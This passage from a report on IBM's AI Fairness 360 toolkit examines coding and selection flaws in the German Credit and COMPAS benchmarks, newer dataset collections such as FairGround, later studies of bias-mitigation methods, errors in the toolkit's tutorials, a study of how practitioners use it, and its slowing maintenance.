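They also offered replacements through a Python package, folktables. It has five prediction tasks based on more recent census surveys: income, public health insurance, changing address, employment and commuting time. The income task alone has about 1.6 million records for 2018. The package covers every US state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, so they could check whether results carry over from one place to another, and often they did not. The effects of mitigation varied greatly by state, and when they trained a model in one state and tested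 it in another, both accuracy and fairness could rise or fall.

### Faults in German Credit

A more basic problem with German Credit is that the widely used original has "severe errors in the coding information", according to *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the corrected version. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, of Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, published a report correcting the dataset.

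One of these errors affects a protected attribute. The dataset records sex only through a code that combines it with marital status. Single men share a code with women who are not single, so the code does not reliably distinguish men from women. Any AIF360 result on German Credit with sex as the protected attribute is therefore close to meaningless, including half of the German Credit results in the 2018 experiment. The results for age do not have this problem.

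The records are also old and unrepresentative. They describe loans from 1973 to 1975, and 300 of the 1,000 are bad because the sample heavily overrepresents bad loans, so the rates in the data are not the bank's real rates. The sample includes only loans that were made, so it omits applicants the bank rejected. The "good" label means that the borrower kept to the contract, so a difference between groups in this label shows a difference in repayment, not how the bank treated applicants.

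Researchers can easily correct the coding in new work. For example, the R package rchallenge supplies a version of the data with Grömping's corrections, according to R Documentation's *german*. But no correction can recover the missing information about sex.

### Faults in COMPAS

COMPAS has errors in both its construction and its labels. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to only some of the defendants. Confirming that someone did not reoffend within two years requires two years of data, so ProPublica dropped non-reoffenders with less than that. But it kept reoffenders with less than two years of data, which made the dataset's reoffending rates artificially high. AIF360 loads this two-year file.

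Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, raise problems that better data processing would not solve. The label records arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same behavior, and the label makes them look more dangerous. Uneven policing can also skew the features, since criminal history consists largely of earlier arrests and convictions. An algorithm that equalizes error rates against this label could leave them unequal when measured against actual offending.

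Selection is also a problem, because researchers can properly observe rearrest only for defendants whom a judge released. Those in jail have little opportunity to be arrested again. If judges treated Black and white defendants differently, the released defendants are not comparable across groups. Bao and colleagues also point out that judges can ignore a risk score, so a fairer score does not necessarily lead to fairer detention.

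They conclude that datasets like COMPAS are a poor fit for benchmarking. Fabris and colleagues credit COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but repeat the advice not to use it for demonstrating new methods, because the results could mislead the wider debate about criminal justice. The dataset is still adequate for checking that software runs correctly, but much less suitable for deciding which algorithm a court should use.

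### A larger collection of datasets

Simson, Fabris and colleagues responded to these problems in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) with FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets and a Python package that loads them. The datasets range in size from 118 to more than 3.2 million records. Because many have several protected attributes, the collection provides 136 "scenarios", each of which combines a dataset with one or more of its protected attributes.

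The FairGround package records which version of a dataset a researcher uses and how missing values are handled. Researchers often refer to a dataset only by name, but Bank Marketing, for example, is four datasets of different sizes. FairGround also provides standard splits into training and test data, and smaller collections for researchers who can't test everything. One collection has five scenarios, which Simson and colleagues chose because mitigation methods behave very differently on them.

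The collection still includes Adult, COMPAS and the original German Credit dataset, along with the corrected version of German Credit and the folktables tasks. Nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States. The collection makes researchers less dependent on a few flawed benchmarks, but they still have to check whether each dataset suits their question.

### Later comparisons of the algorithms

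Simson and colleagues used FairGround to run one of the broadest tests of AIF360's own code. They applied seven mitigation methods and an unmodified baseline to all 136 scenarios, with five random splits each, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently the best. Learning fair representations and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but the first sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and the second often improved fairness while sharply reducing performance. Many interventions changed a metric by no more than 0.01.

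The choice of datasets affected the ranking. Calibrated equalized odds was never the fairest method on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, consistent with its poor results in 2018, but it was the fairest on at least one dataset in the full collection. How well the other features predict the protected attribute mattered for every method.

The study by Simson and colleagues is a reason not to choose an algorithm based on three datasets. However, it did not directly test the 2018 advice because it left out reweighing, optimized pre-processing and reject option classification, the three methods that Bellamy and colleagues recommended.

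Two studies from July 2026 did include reweighing, and they point in different directions. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, analyzed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The abstract does not name the software. Alcarva measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and fairness partly by disparate impact for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group:

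| Model | AUC | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.011. Adversarial debiasing that started from the neural network lowered AUC by 0.027, more than twice as much, for a similar ratio. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. The reweighing result agrees with the 2018 findings and comes from real loan applications rather than an old benchmark, but it covers only one lender and one disadvantaged group.

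Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) had much less success in *FairSelect*. They wrote their own toolkit with 12 methods, including versions of reweighing, prejudice remover and reject option classification, so they tested similar ideas but not AIF360's code. They predicted which of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, would have a stroke within two years, and compared groups defined by both race and gender.

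Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method reduced the gap in error rates, and 27.4% reduced the gap in positive predictions. On average, the two gaps grew by 0.072 and 0.061 respectively. They grew more when methods were combined, by an average of 0.163 and 0.159, although some combinations worked well. Reweighing substantially reduced the gap in error rates for one type of model, a support vector machine, with almost no loss of accuracy.

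This is strong evidence that mitigation can backfire, but the size of the average effect is less certain. Before mitigation, the decision tree had an error-rate gap of 1.000, the largest possible value, which suggests that at least one subgroup contained very few relevant cases. Souligne and colleagues acknowledge that small subgroups make the metrics less reliable. Their test was also unusually hard, because the training and test patients came from different states and years. The stroke rate was 7.1% in the training set and 14.8% in the test set. Ding and colleagues had found that fairness results often do not carry over between states, so the change of state could explain part of the conflict with Alcarva and with the 2018 experiment, which took its training and test records from the same dataset.

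The methods did better on artificial data that Souligne and colleagues designed to contain specific kinds of bias. On this data, single methods reduced the gap in error rates by an average of 0.0175 and lowered accuracy by only 0.0036. A method can therefore work on the problem it was designed for and still fail on patient records, where the source of the disparity is unknown.

Random variation between models could also account for some of the disagreement. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that each group's error rates differed radically between individual models trained on COMPAS. Combining many models into one removed most of these differences and left a gap in false positive rates of only 1.8% to 3%, without any loss of accuracy. A user who trains one model, finds a large gap and applies a mitigation algorithm may therefore be correcting a gap that arose by chance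 in that model. Training several models first would show whether the gap persists.

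## The Python and R packages, the tutorials and their users

Most people meet AIF360's metrics and algorithms through its example code. The examples matter because many users copy them.

### The Python package

The Adult example from the first section is a short program in the appendix to Bellamy and colleagues' paper, with these steps:

| Step | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Calls `AdultDataset()` | 98 features and two protected attributes, race and sex |
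| Split | Calls `split([0.7], shuffle=True, seed=1)` | 31,655 training records and 13,567 test records |
| Measure | Names men as privileged and women as unprivileged, then computes the statistical parity difference | -0.1974 in the training data |
| Reweigh | Creates a `Reweighing` object for the same groups and calls `fit` and `transform` | The same training records with new weights |
| Measure again | Repeats the metric on the reweighted training data | Almost 0 |
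| Check the test data | Applies the same weights to the test records | The difference goes from -0.2021 to -0.0119 |

A small gap remains in the test data because its shares of each group and label differ slightly from those in the training data.

This test is less realistic than it looks because each weight depends on a person's label as well as their group. The user can reweigh the test records only because the dataset already contains everyone's income. A bank could not reweigh new applicants' records this way, since it doesn't yet know who will repay.

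The toolkit now has a second interface that is closer to scikit-learn. According to AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started* guide, the developers prefer this interface and will focus all future work on it. The older one still works. The two can give slightly different results, but the guide calls both valid.

The older interface requires users to convert their data into AIF360's Dataset objects. The newer one accepts DataFrames, the tables that most Python data scientists use, and stores each person's protected attributes in the row labels. Metrics are ordinary functions that take the true labels, the predictions and the name of the protected attribute. A user can also combine a scikit-learn model and a post-processing algorithm in one object that trains the model and corrects its predictions.

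Some algorithms still don't fit scikit-learn's conventions. A scikit-learn pipeline runs several steps in sequence and is designed for pre-processing steps that return altered features. Reweighing returns weights instead, so it can cause problems in a pipeline. The guide suggests a wrapper that handles the reweighing and training in one step.

The newer interface also includes a "bias scan", which searches for the subgroups that a model or dataset disadvantages most. In 2018, Bellamy and colleagues outlined a method for locating disparities that served a similar purpose, but they did not ship it.

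### The R package

Version 0.1.0 of the R package, by de Queiroz and colleagues, came out in June 2020. It calls the Python code through reticulate, a package that runs Python from within R, so R users still need a Python installation. The package includes a function that sets one up.

The R package offers five of the nine original algorithms: reweighing, disparate impact remover, adversarial debiasing, prejudice remover and reject option classification. It includes four datasets (Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and Bank Marketing), and users can load their own data from a file or an R data frame.

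Reject option classification is the only one of the five algorithms that works on a finished model, and the manual's example of it is faulty. The algorithm needs scores, but the example gives it only yes-or-no predictions. The example also produces those predictions by applying a cutoff of 0.5 to R's default output for logistic regression, which is in log-odds rather than probabilities, so the actual cutoff is a probability of about 0.62. The code still runs, but it doesn't apply the algorithm as its inventors designed it.

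### The three launch tutorials

IBM Research launched the toolkit with tutorial notebooks on credit scoring, medical expenditure and classifying face images by gender. The notebooks combine explanations with code that readers can run.

The project recommends starting with the credit tutorial, which checks for a gap between older and younger borrowers in the German Credit dataset. The algorithm it uses has changed over time. In version 0.1.1 of AI Fairness 360, the notebook uses optimized pre-processing, which changes the statistical parity difference from -0.121 to 0.018, putting the younger group slightly ahead. The text around the code misstates some of these figures. It gives the original gap as 19.4% in one place and 12% in another, and the final difference as 0.18250 instead of 0.018250.

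A later notebook, from the "cran" branch of AI Fairness 360, uses reweighing, which changes the difference from -0.170 to exactly 0. The two notebooks prepare the data differently, so their starting values are not comparable. The later one drops the columns on sex and marital status, which avoids the coding error described in the previous section. Neither notebook trains a model, so a beginner who stops there will not have seen any credit decisions.

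In the medical tutorial, a hypothetical organization predicts which people will use a lot of health care, so that nurses can consider them for extra support. The favorable label means at least 10 medical visits or nights in hospital, and it applies to about 17% of people. Non-Hispanic white people are the privileged group, and everyone else is unprivileged.

The version 0.1.1 notebook of AI Fairness 360 trains models on 7,915 people, uses another 4,749 to choose the cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy, and tests the models on 3,166 more. It reports these results on the test data, with disparate impact converted here to the usual ratio:

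| Model | Balanced accuracy | Disparate impact | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.776 | 0.43 | -0.206 |
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.754 | 0.75 | -0.015 |
| Random forest | 0.768 | 0.50 | -0.141 |
| Random forest with reweighing | 0.757 | 0.56 | -0.094 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.709 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.723 | 0.49 | -0.090 |

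Reweighing almost eliminated the average odds difference for logistic regression and lowered balanced accuracy by about 2 points. For the random forest, it removed only a third of the difference. The model selected in the notebook is the reweighted logistic regression, although its disparate impact of 0.75 is below the notebook's own standard of 0.8. Only the prejudice remover met that standard, and it had the lowest accuracy.

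A coding mistake makes the comparison unfair to the disparate impact remover. The notebook selects a cutoff of 0.55 and prints it next to the test results, but the code applies 0.75, the last value it tried. The mistake probably explains much of the drop in balanced accuracy from 0.770 on the data used to choose the cutoff to 0.723 on the test data.

The label is a more serious problem, because the use of care is a poor measure of the need for it. People who are ill but can't afford a doctor make fewer visits. Mahoney and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, using a person's cost to the health system as a measure of their health. If unprivileged people visit doctors less often than privileged people who are equally ill, a model with equal error rates on this label could still overlook many who need help. The notebook in version 0.6.0 of AI Fairness 360 uses the same survey and the same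 three mitigation methods.

The third tutorial shows how to look for bias in software that classifies faces by gender. AIF360 is best suited to tabular data, but most of its metrics need only labels and protected attributes, so users can also apply them to image models.

### The web demonstration and the guidance on metrics

IBM also built a website where people could try the toolkit without programming. In early mock-ups, visitors chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. Bellamy and colleagues found that these choices overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because they weren't yet equipped to make them.

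In the site's final design, visitors first choose one of three datasets. The site then shows five metrics for two protected attributes, and visitors can pick a mitigation algorithm and compare the results before and after. The designers learned from users to color-code values as fair or biased. The site uses the real toolkit to train a logistic regression model, and building the site helped the developers find some bugs. At launch, visitors could not upload their own data.

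The simpler design is easier to use, but it leaves out the hardest choices. Visitors don't have to decide which metric matters or how large a gap is acceptable, but anyone who applies the toolkit to real decisions does.

For those users, IBM provides written guidance, which Mahoney and colleagues repeat and expand. It starts with whether the user cares about individual fairness, group fairness or both. For group fairness, it then distinguishes two worldviews:

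- "We're all equal" holds that all groups have the same abilities, so a gap in the data reflects bias. The guidance recommends statistical parity difference or disparate impact.
- "What you see is what you get" holds that the data reflects each group's abilities accurately. The guidance recommends average odds difference or its absolute version.

Mahoney and colleagues illustrate this with the SAT, a US college admissions test. On the first view, a gap in average scores between groups may come from structural bias and is not evidence of a gap in ability. On the second, the scores predict success in college well enough to compare applicants.

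The choice of metric can change whether a classifier looks fair. The improved loan classifier in the first section looks fair to someone who trusts the labels, because its average odds difference is 0, but unfair to someone who believes the groups are equally able to repay, because its statistical parity difference is -0.15.

The guidance helps users choose a metric that fits their worldview, but it can't settle which worldview is right. That depends on where the labels came from and what the user thinks people are owed. RStudio's *Starting to think about AI Fairness* (2021) similarly calls the choice a technical one "only to a small degree". Mahoney and colleagues recommend using several metrics and choosing them with subject experts and other stakeholders.

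A user who looks at only the difference or only the ratio version of a metric could misjudge how many people a gap affects. Approval rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5 and a difference of only -0.01, while rates of 30% and 60% give the same ratio and a difference of -0.30. The toolkit's advice that the two versions convey essentially the same information, and that users can pick whichever they find more comfortable, is therefore too relaxed.

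In their online guidance, Bellamy and colleagues also advise users on choosing algorithms, mostly on practical grounds. They suggest reweighing for users who cannot change features or labels, and they note that some users may prefer reject option classification because, unlike the two equalized odds methods, it involves no randomness.

### How practitioners used the toolkit

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which researchers watched people try AIF360 and Fairlearn. The eleven industry practitioners who completed the study had all encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before.

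Before the interview, each participant used about 650 records to build a model predicting which students in Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring. In the hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits for about 30 minutes, then chose one and tried to apply it to their model while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran an anonymous survey. Fifty-six people completed at least one section, but only 21 finished the whole survey.

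Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, the approach that failed in Kamiran and Calders' census experiment. None of the seven considered whether other features might reveal the same information.

The software also influenced how participants defined the problem. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category after they saw that the toolkits supported this better. One survey respondent had trouble applying AIF360 at work because many of their models did not make yes-or-no predictions.

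Most participants copied their code directly from the examples. Only one tried to reason through the implications of the choice of metric or sensitive feature. This makes errors in the tutorials and manuals more serious, since users may copy them into their own work.

Participants liked AIF360's breadth, its references to research and its well-organized code, and some wanted to use it mainly to learn about fairness. In the survey, 32 of 39 respondents said they would likely explore a toolkit to learn the concepts. Eight of the 11 interviewees remarked on how closely Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn. AIF360's commands follow scikit-learn too, but having to convert data into Dataset objects may have made the resemblance less obvious. Several participants also praised Fairlearn's visual dashboard, since discontinued, because it would help them explain results to colleagues who were not engineers.

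The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts. The short session may also have encouraged copying. But participants said they face similar time pressure at work, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The results are stronger evidence of how newcomers behave than of which toolkit is better.

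Other evidence on usability is anecdotal. Staff on a University of Edinburgh course reported that some commands in the credit tutorial did not work, without saying which, so they prepared their own version for students. Installation is one possible source of trouble, since AIF360 needs specific versions of many other packages, and its developers strongly recommend keeping it in a separate Python environment.

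IBM's authors had asked for much more caution than most of Deng and colleagues' participants showed. In 2020, Mahoney and colleagues wrote that people should use the toolkit only in "a very limited setting", meaning decisions that allocate something or assess a risk, with clearly defined protected attributes and a statistical idea of equal treatment. Even there, they considered it a starting point for discussion among stakeholders. They added that its tools address "only a narrow sliver of overall fairness issues" and should be used alongside procedural and organizational measures. Bellamy and colleagues had noted in 2018 that the toolkit deals with how benefits are distributed, not with compensating people for harm.

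These limits are sensible, but the toolkit's own materials do not always follow them. The face tutorial appears to fall outside the recommended setting, because classifying a face as male or female does not allocate anything or assess a risk. The credit tutorial, which most beginners see first, goes from measuring a gap to removing it without discussing why the gap exists.

### Later versions and maintenance

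IBM moved the project to the Linux Foundation in July 2020, where it became an LF AI incubation project with a mailing list for technical governance. The toolkit had already grown to 77 metrics and 10 algorithms by early that year, according to Mahoney and colleagues. The tenth algorithm was the meta fair classifier, which takes a fairness metric as input and trains a model to satisfy it.

By August 2025, the introductory page of AI Fairness 360's code repository listed 15 entries under mitigation algorithms, six more than in 2018:

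- the meta fair classifier
- rich subgroup fairness, which looks for unfairness in subgroups that combine several attributes
- exponentiated gradient reduction and grid search reduction, which turn a fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems
- fair data adaptation, which uses a causal model to adjust the data
- a pair of methods for individual fairness, which train models to treat similar people similarly

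Grid search reduction can also handle models that predict a number, so it partly answers the survey respondent's complaint.

Versions 0.6.0 and 0.6.1 came out in 2024, but development then slowed sharply. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, an index page with data from around September 2025, shows only two code changes in the latest year it covers. The project accepted one of the nine changes people proposed that year, and it had 210 open issues. It has depended heavily on one developer, Samuel Hoffman, who made 160 of its 358 recorded code changes.

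Interest in the toolkit has held up better. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. Deng and colleagues reported 1,600 stars for the toolkit, and Ecosyste.ms counted 2,641. Ecosyste.ms also recorded about 21,600 downloads of the Python package in a month, although automated systems often account for many downloads.

AIF360's support for new Python versions has fallen behind because of the slowdown. In August 2025, the repository listed versions 3.8 to 3.11 as supported, although 3.12 and 3.13 were already out. Organizations that rely on AIF360 may have to keep an older version of Python for it and fix any errors themselves.
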